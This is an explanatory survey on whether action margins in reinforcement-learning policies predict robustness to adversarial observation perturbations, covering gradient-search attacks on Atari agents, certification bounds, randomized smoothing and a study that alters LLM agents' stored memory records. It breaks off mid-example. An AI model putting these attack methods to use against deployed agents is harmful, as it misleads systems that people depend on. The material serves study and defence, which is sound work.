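# Action Margins as Predictors of Adversarial Robustness in Reinforcement Learning

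## How a policy picks an action and how the gap is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A trained agent follows a policy, a rule that scores every available action based on what the agent observes. The policy is usually a neural network, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest score. The action margin is the gap between that score and the other scores. In a game, the margin is large when one move scores far above the rest and small when the top two moves are nearly tied.

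A wide margin ought to make a decision hard to disturb. If an attacker or a faulty sensor slightly alters what the agent observes, the scores also shift slightly, and an action with a wide margin should still score highest. But does the margin predict how hard it is to push the policy into another action? And does a policy with wide margins also keep earning reward while someone interferes with its observations?

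If the action margin predicted robustness, it would be useful because it takes almost no extra computation. The network already computes all its scores in one forward pass (a single run from input to output), and finding the margin takes one subtraction. Engineers would ideally know the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the observation that puts a different action on top, but there is no practical, general way to compute it exactly for deep networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) argues for an easily computed substitute in image classifiers, where attacking every new input takes too long for real-time use.

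An attack here is a search in which a program alters the observation slightly, checks the scores, uses the network's gradients to find a more damaging alteration, and repeats. The nearest successful alteration it finds gives only an upper bound on the input margin, because the search may have missed a nearer one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran 10-step searches against agents playing Atari games, and 50-step searches against the most robust ones. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the search starts over on every frame.

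Checking every possibility is feasible only on tiny problems. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studied a defence that finds the worst case among the true states that could have produced an observation. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task whose observation is four numbers, the defence tried two values for each number, or 16 candidates per decision. An Atari agent typically receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the same two-value grid would have 2 to the power 28,224 points.

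### From observation to action

The state, s, is the true situation of the environment, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong. The agent takes an action, a, and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. This is a Markov decision process. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ below 1.

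Some agents learn Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, and its policy is to take the action with the largest estimate, called the greedy action. Huang, Papernot and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that this makes a DQN policy deterministic, meaning that the same observation always yields the same action.

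Other agents learn the policy directly. Among the standard training methods of this sort are A3C, TRPO and PPO. With a finite list of actions, the network puts out one raw score per action, called a logit and written z, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [sum of exp(z(b)) over all actions b]

The agent then either samples an action from these probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is again the greedy action. Q-values are in units of reward, so a lead of 0.5 means 0.5 more expected discounted reward. Logits, by contrast, have no unit, and adding 100 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

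### A small change to what the agent observes

An observation perturbation changes only the agent's input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that steers by GPS. The receiver reports a position slightly off the true one, so the car plans a route that is sensible for the reported position and hits a wall near its real one. The reward and the next state still depend on where the car actually is, so any loss comes from the agent choosing a bad action, as Venkatesh and colleagues stress.

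The problem is trivial if the attacker has no limit, because an attacker who can show the agent anything can make it do anything. The perturbation budget, ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Size is measured with a norm, and the same ε means something quite different under different norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, ε caps the change to any single pixel, and the attacker may change every pixel by that much at once. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε caps the straight-line length of the whole change.

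An attack can drive an agent's score to the minimum. Zhang and colleagues scaled Atari pixels to run from 0 to 1 and allowed a change of 1/255, which is one brightness step on the usual 8-bit scale. Their ordinary DQN won Pong 21 to 0 without an attacker. When a 10-step search chose the changes to its frames, it scored −21, the worst possible result, in all 50 episodes. On Freeway, a road-crossing game, the score fell from 34 to 0. Huang and colleagues had earlier used a one-step attack that needed less computation. With a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, it cut an agent's score by half or more in many cases. Rounding those altered frames back to 8-bit images restores the originals.

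Perturbing the network's input in Pong doesn't change the best move, because the ball is still in the same place, but it can change which action the network scores highest. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on the observation that a true state and its perturbed version typically share the same optimal action.

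### What "robust" can mean

People call a policy robust when it has any of several properties, and a policy can have one of them without the others.

The narrowest kind of robustness concerns a single decision and requires only that the greedy action stay the same. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define it for a state as the largest budget within which no perturbation changes the action, which is the same quantity as the input margin. A greedy action is certified for a given budget if someone has proved that no perturbation within that budget changes it, and the action certification rate is the share of visited states where such a proof exists. The policy may also keep its action in states without a proof. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021) instead measures the share of time steps on which the agent, given a disturbed observation, takes the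 action it would have taken given the clean one. This measure covers only the disturbances that occurred, so a worse one of the same size may exist.

For an agent that samples its actions, it is natural to measure how a perturbation changes the whole probability distribution. The standard measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If a perturbation changes the probabilities from (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) to (0.47, 0.48, 0.05), the greedy action changes, but the distance is only 0.01 and a sampling agent behaves almost exactly as before. A change from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) leaves the greedy action the same, but the distance is 0.58 and the agent now picks a different action 60% of the time. For a DQN, a change in the greedy action and a change in the distribution are the same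 thing, as Zhang and colleagues note, because all the probability is on one action and the distance can only be 0 or 1.

Robustness can also be measured by reward, which is what the agent's owner cares about. Wu and colleagues define it as a guaranteed lower bound on total reward when the attacker may perturb every observation. An action can change without changing the reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which trains networks to keep their actions apart under perturbation, tolerates overlap between two actions of nearly equal Q-value because swapping them does no harm. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) show that in a game of Pong, a perturbation while the ball is far from the paddle does not reduce the reward, whereas one as the ball arrives turns an upward move into a downward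 one and the agent loses the point.

The action margin describes the greedy action in one state. Any claim that it also limits changes in the action probabilities or the reward needs further argument.

### Five measures

Number the actions in a state from the highest score to the lowest, so that action 1 is the greedy action, action 2 the runner-up and action n the last. Write p for probabilities, z for logits and Q for Q-values. The measures in use are then:

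- Probability margin: p₁ − p₂
- Logit margin: z₁ − z₂
- Value gap: Q₁ − Q₂
- Relative action preference: p₁ − pₙ
- Entropy: −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the top two actions' probabilities. Dividing the softmax formula for action 1 by the one for action 2 cancels their shared denominator and leaves p₁/p₂ = exp(z₁ − z₂), so z₁ − z₂ = ln(p₁/p₂). A logit margin of 0.69 therefore means that the greedy action is about twice as probable as the runner-up, regardless of the other actions' probabilities.

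The probability margin does depend on the other actions. If m is the logit margin, then

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ + p₂) × tanh(m/2)

where tanh is a curve that climbs from 0 and flattens out just below 1. With only two actions the first factor is 1 and each margin fixes the other. With more, the probability margin shrinks as the also-rans take a larger share. The flattening matters as well. In the two-action case a logit margin of 1 gives a probability margin of 0.46, a logit margin of 5 gives 0.987, and a logit margin of 10 gives 0.9999. A doubled lead in the logits can be almost invisible in the probabilities.

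The value gap has the longest history, under the name "action gap". *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) used it to explain why agents often play almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. If two actions have true values of 2.0 and 1.5, the better action still gets the higher estimate as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.25, half the gap. More accurate estimates would not improve the agent's choice in that state. In a simple random-walk problem with 500 states, the loss in performance shrank almost twice as fast as the error in the values, on a logarithmic scale. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) uses the same definition, the value difference between the best and second-best action.

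This original argument is about errors in the values at the correct state. An attacker who alters observations changes the network's input, so the network computes new values. How much those values change depends on the network's sensitivity, meaning how fast the difference between two action scores can change as the observation changes. A gap measured at one point does not measure this sensitivity, though the value gap does show how much is lost by choosing the wrong action. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration (2014)* notes that a large gap makes the agent less likely to confuse the best action with another, but makes the mistake more harmful when it happens.

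That holds for the gap between true values, but a DQN's gap is between estimated values and can be large even in states where those estimates are wrong.

Relative action preference compares the top action with the bottom one. Lin and colleagues devised it to decide when an attack is worth launching, so it is a measure of how much the choice seems to matter more than of how close the runner-up is. A DQN has no probabilities, so they made some by putting its Q-values through a softmax:

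p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / [sum of exp(Q(s, b)/T) over all actions b]

The temperature T is a positive number that sets how strongly the softmax favours the action with the largest Q-value. They set it to 1, as did Huang and colleagues, who needed probabilities to compute gradients for their attacks. Huang and colleagues' DQN agents still chose the action with the largest Q-value. Since the logits here are the Q-values divided by T, the logit margin of a softmax policy is the value gap divided by T.

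Entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and ln n when all n actions are equally likely. It does not identify a runner-up action, but it is an alternative to the margin as a predictor of robustness, especially for policies that sample their actions.

### Where they disagree

With two actions, the four measures that use probabilities or logits all put states in the same order. A third action is enough to break the agreement. Here are three states of an imaginary policy:

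| State | Probabilities | Probability margin | Logit margin | Relative action preference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.63, 0.35, 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

In state A, the policy gives nearly equal probability to two actions and almost none to the third. Its probability margin is only 0.01, which by that measure makes it the easiest of the three states to flip. But its relative action preference is 0.43, well above B's 0.25, and its entropy is lower than B's, so by those two measures A looks more settled than B. An attacker who wants any change of action would target A, while one who wants to force the worst action would look at the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions.

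Even the probability margin and the logit margin can rank states differently, as B and C show. C has the larger probability margin, 0.28 against 0.25, but B has the larger logit margin because its most probable action is twice as probable as the second, compared with 1.8 times in C. A study that reports a correlation between "the action gap" and robustness has to name its measure, because another measure could order the states differently.

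### Temperature and scale

The most serious trouble with raw probability margins comes from the temperature. Take a DQN that assigns Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0 to three actions, and put them through the softmax at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Probability margin | Logit margin | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.361, 0.343, 0.296 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
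| 0.1 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.5 |

The probability margin ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but the greedy action is the same in every row. Temperature doesn't change the greedy action for any other input either, because dividing a list of numbers by the same positive T never changes which is largest. A perturbation that flips the greedy action at one temperature therefore flips it at all of them, so every input margin stays the same. The difference between a probability margin of 0.02 and one of 0.99 can come from temperature alone, with no difference in how robust the greedy action is.

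If the agent samples its actions, temperature does change behaviour. Lowering it widens the margin between the top two action probabilities, but can also make a perturbation change the policy more. Suppose a perturbation swaps the top two Q-values, from (2.0, 1.5, 0) to (1.5, 2.0, 0). The action probabilities then move by a total variation distance of 0.23 at temperature 1 and 0.99 at temperature 0.1.

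This can happen without any change to the temperature setting. Multiplying every reward in a game by ten also multiplies the optimal Q-values by ten but leaves the best actions unchanged. A softmax at temperature 1 over the new values gives the same probabilities as one at temperature 0.1 over the old values. Similarly, doubling the weights and biases in the last layer of a policy network doubles every logit. Training sets this scale as a by-product. For instance, PPO typically includes a term that rewards entropy to encourage exploration, as Li and colleagues mention, and strengthening that term pushes the probabilities closer together.

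Learning rules can also widen the value gap. Bellemare and colleagues give a toy problem in which an agent can abstain or eat cake, which brings an immediate reward but risks leaving the agent permanently in a bad state. Abstaining is better by a small amount e. Their modified rule for computing Q-values widens the gap to e/(1 − γ/2), about 1.8 times as large when γ is 0.9, and abstaining is still the best action.

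If two separately trained policies have average probability margins of 0.9 and 0.3, the first is therefore not necessarily harder to attack, because the difference may be due entirely to scale. A comparison across policies has to control for scale, and some of the obvious ways of doing so are better than others.

Dividing the value gap by the size of the values is a poor way to normalize it. This removes the effect of multiplying the rewards but makes the result depend on constants added to the values. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning (2019)* describes a learning experiment, with no attacker, that used extra rewards to raise all action values by 100. In the example above, the same increase would shrink the gap of 0.5 from 25% of the top value to about 0.5%, without changing the greedy action or the softmax probabilities. The experiment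 tested whether small relative gaps explain poor learning, and the results contradicted that hypothesis.

Comparing margins within one policy is safer than comparing them across policies. All of a policy's states share a temperature, so ranking them by logit margin or value gap gives the same order at any temperature. Ranking them by probability margin can give a different order when the temperature changes. In the earlier table, state C has a larger probability margin than B at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, the same policy gives the reverse order, with margins of 0.91 for B and 0.90 for C.

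To compare different policies, it is better to divide the gap by its sensitivity to the input. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the gap and the sensitivity by ten, so their ratio doesn't change. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* divides the chosen action's lead over each competing action by the sensitivity of that lead, and uses the smallest result as its robustness score. Ngnawé and colleagues make a related correction one layer before the output. They calculate the distance to the point where two classes tie by dividing the difference between their logits by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. That divisor can be read from the network's last layer. The sensitivity of the whole network to its input is much harder to compute, so using it loses much of the margin's appeal as a measure that takes little computation.

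## What theorems say about the gap and the perturbation needed to change the action

*Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* gives a theorem for the ratio of gap to sensitivity. The theorem supports CLEVER-Q, a robustness score for DQNs adapted from the CLEVER score for image classifiers.

Take a state s in which the network has a single greedy action, a₁. For every other action b, write the lead of a₁ over b as

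g_b(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, b)

The value gap is the smallest of these leads. Let L_b be the sensitivity of the lead over b, so that moving the observation by a distance d never changes that lead by more than L_b × d. Then no perturbation δ can change the greedy action as long as

‖δ‖ < the smallest value of g_b(s) / L_b over all competitors b

The proof uses the fact that a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ lowers the lead of a₁ over b by at most L_b‖δ‖, so g_b(s + δ) is at least g_b(s) − L_b‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ is smaller than g_b(s)/L_b, this lower bound is positive and a₁ still beats b. If ‖δ‖ is smaller than g_b(s)/L_b for every competitor b, a₁ still beats them all.

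The sensitivity bound has to hold throughout a ball of some radius R around the state, because the perturbed observation can land anywhere in it. If the smallest ratio exceeds R, the theorem guarantees safety only up to R. The proof does not rule out a tie when the perturbation's size exactly equals the smallest ratio, so the guarantee covers only perturbations strictly smaller than that ratio.

Here are two states with two actions each:

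| Value gap | Sensitivity | Guaranteed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |

The gap in the lower row is four times as large, but the guaranteed radius is only a fifth as large. A wider gap strengthens the guarantee only if the sensitivity doesn't grow along with it.

The value gap measures only the lead over the runner-up, but a lower-ranked action can set a tighter limit on the guarantee. Suppose the three Q-values in a state are 5.0, 4.5 and 3.0. The lead over the runner-up is 0.5, and if its sensitivity is 0.5, the runner-up can't take over within a distance of 1.0. The lead over the third action is 2.0, but if its sensitivity is 10, the guarantee against that action extends only to 0.2. This can easily happen when the top two actions do nearly the same thing. For example, two of the six actions in Atari Pong move the paddle up. Their scores should rise and fall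 together as the picture changes, so the gap between them stays small but steady, while the score for moving down can change a lot relative to both.

### How the norm enters

Sensitivity depends on the norm that limits the attacker. For a tiny perturbation, the change in a lead is the sum of each input's slope times its change. The list of slopes is the gradient.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every input by ε in the direction that lowers the lead, so the lead falls by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best move is directly opposite the gradient, and the lead falls by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. The ℓ1 norm limits the total change across inputs, so the attacker puts all of it into the input with the steepest slope, and the lead falls by ε times that slope's absolute value. In each case, the norm applied to the gradient is the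 dual of the norm applied to the perturbation. If the perturbation is measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient is measured in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If the gap depends on two inputs, with slopes 3 and −4, its sensitivity is 7 under ℓ∞, 5 under ℓ2 and 4 under ℓ1. When the gap is 0.7, perturbations of size up to 0.1, 0.14 and 0.175, respectively, don't change the action.

The differences are far greater for images. Suppose each of the 28,224 numbers that an Atari agent typically receives has a slope of 0.001, up or down. The ℓ2 sensitivity is then 0.168, but the ℓ∞ sensitivity is 28.2. No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.30 could erase a lead of 0.05. Under ℓ∞, the same guarantee covers only changes below 0.0018 per pixel, less than half a brightness step.

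### Why a small gap does not prove fragility

The true input margin can be much larger than the theorem's lower bound. Suppose an observation is a single number x, currently 0, and the lead over the only competitor is 0.2 + |x|. The lead changes at a rate of 1 per unit of x, so the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.2. But the lead grows as x moves in either direction, so no perturbation will change the action. If the lead were 0.2 − x, the gap and the sensitivity would be the same, but the two actions would tie at x = 0.2.

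In a large network, the steepest slope in the ball may occur in only one small region, or it may point away from a tie between actions. The formula assumes that slope everywhere in the ball and in every direction. A small gap therefore gives a state a weak guarantee, but it doesn't show that a small perturbation can change the action. For the same reason, the ranking of states by guaranteed radius may differ from their ranking by true input margin.

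### Estimating the sensitivity

The sensitivity is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, which no one can compute directly for a deep network. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* estimates it by sampling, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples.

A program draws random points in the ball and computes the gradient of the lead at each one. The largest gradient norm in the sample is almost certainly below the true maximum, because the sample is unlikely to include the steepest point. So the program draws many batches, keeps the largest norm from each, and fits the kind of distribution that such maxima tend to follow. The endpoint of that distribution is the estimate of the sensitivity.

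A radius computed from a sampled sensitivity is not a certificate, because the sample can miss the steepest region and underestimate the sensitivity, which makes the radius too large. If a steep region fills one millionth of the ball, 10,000 random points have a 99% chance of all missing it, but an attack that follows gradients may still find it. The theorem holds for the true sensitivity, but a CLEVER-Q score is reliable only if the estimate is accurate.

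### Bounding the scores

An upper bound on the sensitivity, or direct bounds on the scores, would avoid overestimating the perturbation needed to change the action. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a guaranteed lower bound on each Q-value over all the states that could have produced an observation.

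Everett and colleagues start with an interval for each input and pass the intervals through the network layer by layer. If a sensor reads 0.4 and the budget is 0.1, its interval runs from 0.3 to 0.5. The weighted sums in each layer are easy to handle, but the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, is harder. If a unit's interval is entirely positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is entirely negative, the output is 0. If the interval straddles 0, they replace the ReLU with two parallel lines, one below it and one above. For an interval from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1), where z is the ReLU's input. At z = 0 the true output is 0, and the lines give 0 and 0.75.

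Once linear bounds replace the ReLUs, the lower bound on each Q-value is a linear function of the input. Its minimum over the ball is its value at the observation minus the dual norm of its slopes, after each slope is multiplied by the budget for that input. Separate budgets are useful in robotics, where one input may be a position in metres and another an angle.

Exact bounds would be tighter, but finding them is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on large networks. The straight-line version is fast. The method that Everett and colleagues build on can check a network that classifies handwritten digits, for a given image, in under 200 milliseconds. The result is less accurate because each unit whose input range includes both negative and positive values can loosen the bound. If the network has no such units, the bound is exact.

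Bounds like these can certify a greedy action. If its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other action, no perturbation within the budget can change the choice. If the check fails, the choice may still be safe. Suppose one action's score lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and another's between 0.9 and 2.1. The ranges overlap, so the check fails, but if the two scores always move together, the first action keeps a lead of 0.5 and the choice can't change. Bounding the lead directly, instead of bounding each score separately, avoids this problem.

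Everett and colleagues also use their bounds to choose actions. An agent has to act even when its greedy action fails the check, so they have it take the action with the highest lower bound. For example, action 1 might score 2.0 at the observation, with bounds of 0.5 and 2.4, while action 2 scores 1.8, with bounds of 1.5 and 2.0. An ordinary DQN would take action 1, which leads by 0.2, but the robust rule takes action 2 because its worst case is better. The bounds also limit how much the agent can lose by this choice. By the network's own Q-values, no action can be worth more than 2.4 in the true state and action 2 is worth at least 1.5, so the agent gives up at most 0.9. The analysis assumes that training found the optimal Q-values, which may not be true.

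It is unclear how far this method extends to images. Everett and colleagues report testing it on Atari Pong as well as on CartPole and pedestrian avoidance, but Wu and colleagues left it out of their Atari comparison because they considered it suitable only for low-dimensional tasks.

### Smoothing with known noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of measuring sensitivity by changing the policy. Cohen and colleagues established the method for image classifiers in 2019. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the class that wins the most votes. If the winner's share of the votes is p_A and the runner-up's is p_B, no perturbation can change the winner if its ℓ2 length is below

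(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 1.28σ. These shares are not softmax probabilities, and a class with a softmax probability of 0.99 on the clean image can still lose the vote when noise is added.

A DQN puts out values instead of votes, so Wu and colleagues average the values. Their smoothed Q-value for an action is the mean of the network's Q-values over noisy copies of the observation, and the smoothed policy takes the action with the highest mean. Two observations that are close together have clouds of noisy copies that mostly overlap, so their averages can't differ by much, however jagged the original network is. If the network's values lie between V_min and V_max, the sensitivity of each smoothed Q-value is at most

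[(V_max − V_min)/σ] × √(2/π)

The noise limits how sensitive the smoothed values are to perturbations, so this expression gives a radius from the gap between those values without using the slopes of the network.

Suppose the values range from 0 to 10, σ is 0.1, and the top two smoothed values are 7 and 5. The sensitivity is at most 79.8. A perturbation can lower the top value while raising the second, so the guaranteed radius is the gap of 2 divided by twice 79.8, or 0.0125.

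Wu and colleagues prove a sharper version. They first rescale each smoothed value to its position in the range, so 7 becomes 0.7 and 5 becomes 0.5. The radius is then

(σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(0.7) − Φ⁻¹(0.5)] = 0.05 × 0.524 = 0.026

The proof resembles that of the CLEVER-Q theorem. Once converted by Φ⁻¹ and multiplied by σ, each action's score changes by at most the length of the perturbation. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by at most twice that length, so to make the actions tie, the attacker needs a perturbation at least half as long as the gap.

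The radius depends on where the values lie in the range as well as on the gap. Smoothed values of 9.5 and 7.5 also have a gap of 2, but their radius is 0.049, nearly twice as large. Multiplying all the values by ten or adding 100 to them leaves the radius unchanged, because the range changes in the same way. In a smoothed policy, the second-best action always determines the radius, since every action has the same bound on its sensitivity. Each lower-ranked action has a larger radius within which the policy can't switch to it. If the third action in the earlier example has a smoothed value of 2, a perturbation shorter than 0.068 might switch the policy to the second-best action but can't switch it to the third.

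In practice a program has to estimate the averages, which Wu and colleagues did with 10,000 noisy copies per decision, taking between 2 and 9 seconds. To allow for sampling error, they subtract a little from the top value and add the same amount to the runner-up. At their chosen confidence level, this allowance is 1.2% of the range, and it reduces the radius in the example from 0.026 to 0.023. A smoothed gap below about 2.4% of the range is too small to certify. They estimate V_min and V_max from sampled play and clip any value that falls outside, so a poor estimate of the range doesn't invalidate the certificate.

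A larger σ adds more noise, which lowers the sensitivity but also blurs the differences between actions and so narrows the gap. The best σ therefore depends on the game and on how the network was trained.

On Freeway, two networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations kept their normal scores even with noise of σ = 4, which is four times the full brightness range of a pixel. Their certified radii rose above 2.0, while the radius of a network trained by the adversarial-loss method peaked at 1.6, at σ = 1. The ordinary DQN's score fell quickly as the noise increased, and its certified radius stayed low at every σ. These radii are ℓ2 lengths, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Changing all 28,224 numbers of a typical Atari input by one brightness step gives a length of 0.66, so a radius of 2.0 is about three times the size of that change.

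Pong tolerated far less noise, with a suitable σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all the networks. With 10,000 copies, the formula gives a radius of at most 2.25σ, even if the top two values lie at opposite ends of the range. At σ = 0.03, every radius is therefore below 0.07, about a tenth of the length of a one-step change to every pixel. Wu and colleagues conclude that Freeway is the more stable game. It probably helps that moving up is the right action in Freeway most of the time.

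The radius in Pong also varied with the ball's movement. It was low while the ball flew towards the opponent, rose as the ball came back towards the agent, and dropped after the opponent missed. The formula should produce this pattern, because the values of the actions differ most when the next move decides the point.

These results don't test whether the gap predicts robustness in an ordinary policy. The radius increases with the smoothed gap by construction, and its guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy, not to the original network. That network might have a large gap at the clean observation but a negative one almost everywhere around it, and the smoothed policy would then choose another action.

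### Errors in the learned values

The oldest theorem about the value gap concerns a different kind of disturbance. Farahmand (2011) considered an agent that acts greedily on estimated Q-values and bounded how much reward it loses because the estimates are off. If the largest error in any estimate is e, the expected loss is at most a constant times

e^(1+ζ)

where ζ (zeta) is 0 or more and describes how rare small gaps are in the problem.

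The exponent can be explained with a single decision between two actions. An error of up to e in each value can reverse the choice only if the true gap is at most 2e, so a mistake loses at most 2e in value. If the share of states with a gap below t is at most some constant times t^ζ, then the share of states with mistakes is at most proportional to e^ζ. The loss from each mistake is at most proportional to e, so the average loss is at most proportional to e^(1+ζ). Halving the error therefore halves the bound when ζ is 0 and cuts it to a quarter when ζ is 1, which is close to what happened in the 500-state random walk. Farahmand also showed how the gaps affect approximate value iteration, a family of methods that improve their value estimates in repeated rounds.

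An attack on the observation bypasses this protection. Even if the learned values are exactly right, so that e is 0 and the theorem guarantees no loss, an attacker can mislead the agent just as the false GPS reading misleads the car.

The theorem still applies if the attack counts as part of the error. An agent under attack acts greedily on shifted scores. If each score has sensitivity L and the attacker's budget is ε, the shifted scores can be wrong by as much as e + Lε. With an error of 0.1, a sensitivity of 50 and a budget of 0.01, the total error is 0.6, six times the original. When ζ is 1, this makes the bound on the loss 36 times as large. So the value gap does limit the damage from an attack, but the limit also depends on sensitivity, and in a deep network Lε can be much larger than e.

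Random disturbances also change the lead much less than chosen ones of the same size. The earlier Atari agent has 28,224 inputs, each with a slope of 0.001. If every pixel moves by one brightness step in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the lead typically changes by about 0.0007. If an attacker picks the directions, all the effects add up and the lead falls by 0.11, which is 168 times as much. The attack would erase a lead of 0.05, but the noise would not. Playing well despite noisy sensors or rough value estimates therefore doesn't show that an agent's gaps are wide enough to stop an attacker.

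### Bounds for agents with memory and for pruned networks

The same reasoning applies to disturbances of an agent's memory. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *REPLAYLENS*, study agents, including some built on large language models, that consult stored results of past actions. They alter the stored record, for example by swapping which result belongs to which action, and count how many later decisions change.

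The bound applies to an agent that picks the action with the highest score. If the perturbation moves the memory state by a distance h, and each score changes by at most L per unit of that distance, a decision can change only if its margin is 2Lh or less. The factor of 2 arises because the chosen action's score can fall by Lh while another action's score rises by Lh. The share of decisions that change is therefore no larger than the share with margins of 2Lh or less. For example, if L = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1, and if three out of ten decisions have margins that small, at most three can change.

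Under this form of the bound, the average margin is a poor summary of robustness. An agent with five margins of 2 and five of 0.01 has an average margin of about 1, but half its decisions could change. An agent whose ten margins are all 0.5 has half that average, but none of its decisions can change at the same threshold.

Xu and colleagues state that the bound does not estimate the margins or the sizes of the perturbations in a hosted model. In one of their experiments, moving intact records to new positions changed between 54% and 80% of the decisions of five small recurrent networks, which read the records in sequence. These rates alone can't show whether small margins, high sensitivity or both caused the changes.

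*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the sensitivity but leaves out the gap. It studies pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. The sizes of the weights in each layer give a limit on how much that layer can amplify a change in its input. Multiplying these limits together, along with one for each activation function, gives a bound L̃ on the sensitivity of the whole network. Setting a weight to zero never increases any of the limits, so pruning never increases L̃.

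For a softmax policy, they show that the total variation distance between the action probabilities before and after a perturbation is at most c × L̃ × ε, and from that they derive a bound on lost reward. They give c as 1/4, which is too small by a factor of √2. With two equally likely actions, raising one logit by a small amount h and lowering the other by h shifts the probabilities by about 0.5h, but the stated formula allows only 0.35h. Correcting the constant doesn't affect the result about pruning, because the same constant applies before and after pruning.

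This bound does not include the action margin, but it is easy to add. A perturbation of size ε changes the difference between two logits by at most √2 × L̃ × ε, so the greedy action cannot change as long as ε is below the logit margin divided by √2 × L̃. Pruning lowers L̃ but also changes the logits, so it can improve the sensitivity bound and still weaken the guarantee for the greedy action. For example, if pruning lowers L̃ from 10 to 8 and the logit margin from 2 to 1, the guaranteed radius falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

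The true sensitivity can also increase when L̃ decreases. For example, suppose a network has one input and two hidden units that compute the same thing, and its output is the value of one unit minus the value of the other. The output is always 0, so its sensitivity is 0. If pruning removes one of the two output connections, the output starts to follow the input and the sensitivity rises to 1, while L̃ falls from 2 to 1.4. The claim in the paper's title is therefore true of the bound but not necessarily of the network.

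Multiplying the layers' limits also makes L̃ very loose. The hidden layers in Pedley and colleagues' networks are 256 units wide, and a random orthogonal matrix of that size multiplies L̃ by about 14 even though it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. Pedley and colleagues also derive a local bound from the gradients at the state and a term for how quickly those gradients change nearby. This bound is often much tighter, but they note that pruning can make it larger.

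## Whether larger gaps go with harder-to-change actions in measurements

The theorems guarantee each state a radius within which no perturbation changes the action, but the smallest perturbation that does change it can be much larger. Only measurement can show whether states with larger action margins also need larger perturbations to change the action. The direct test uses one trained policy and many states. For each state, it records the action margin and searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the greedy action, which gives an estimate of the input margin. If the action margin predicts robustness, the two numbers should rank the states in roughly the same order.

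### Comparing two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. For every pair of states, check whether the one with the larger action margin also has the larger input margin. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Here are four imaginary states:

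| State | Logit margin | Input margin (brightness steps) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.5 | 1 |
| X | 1.2 | 4 |
| Y | 2.0 | 3 |
| Z | 3.1 | 6 |

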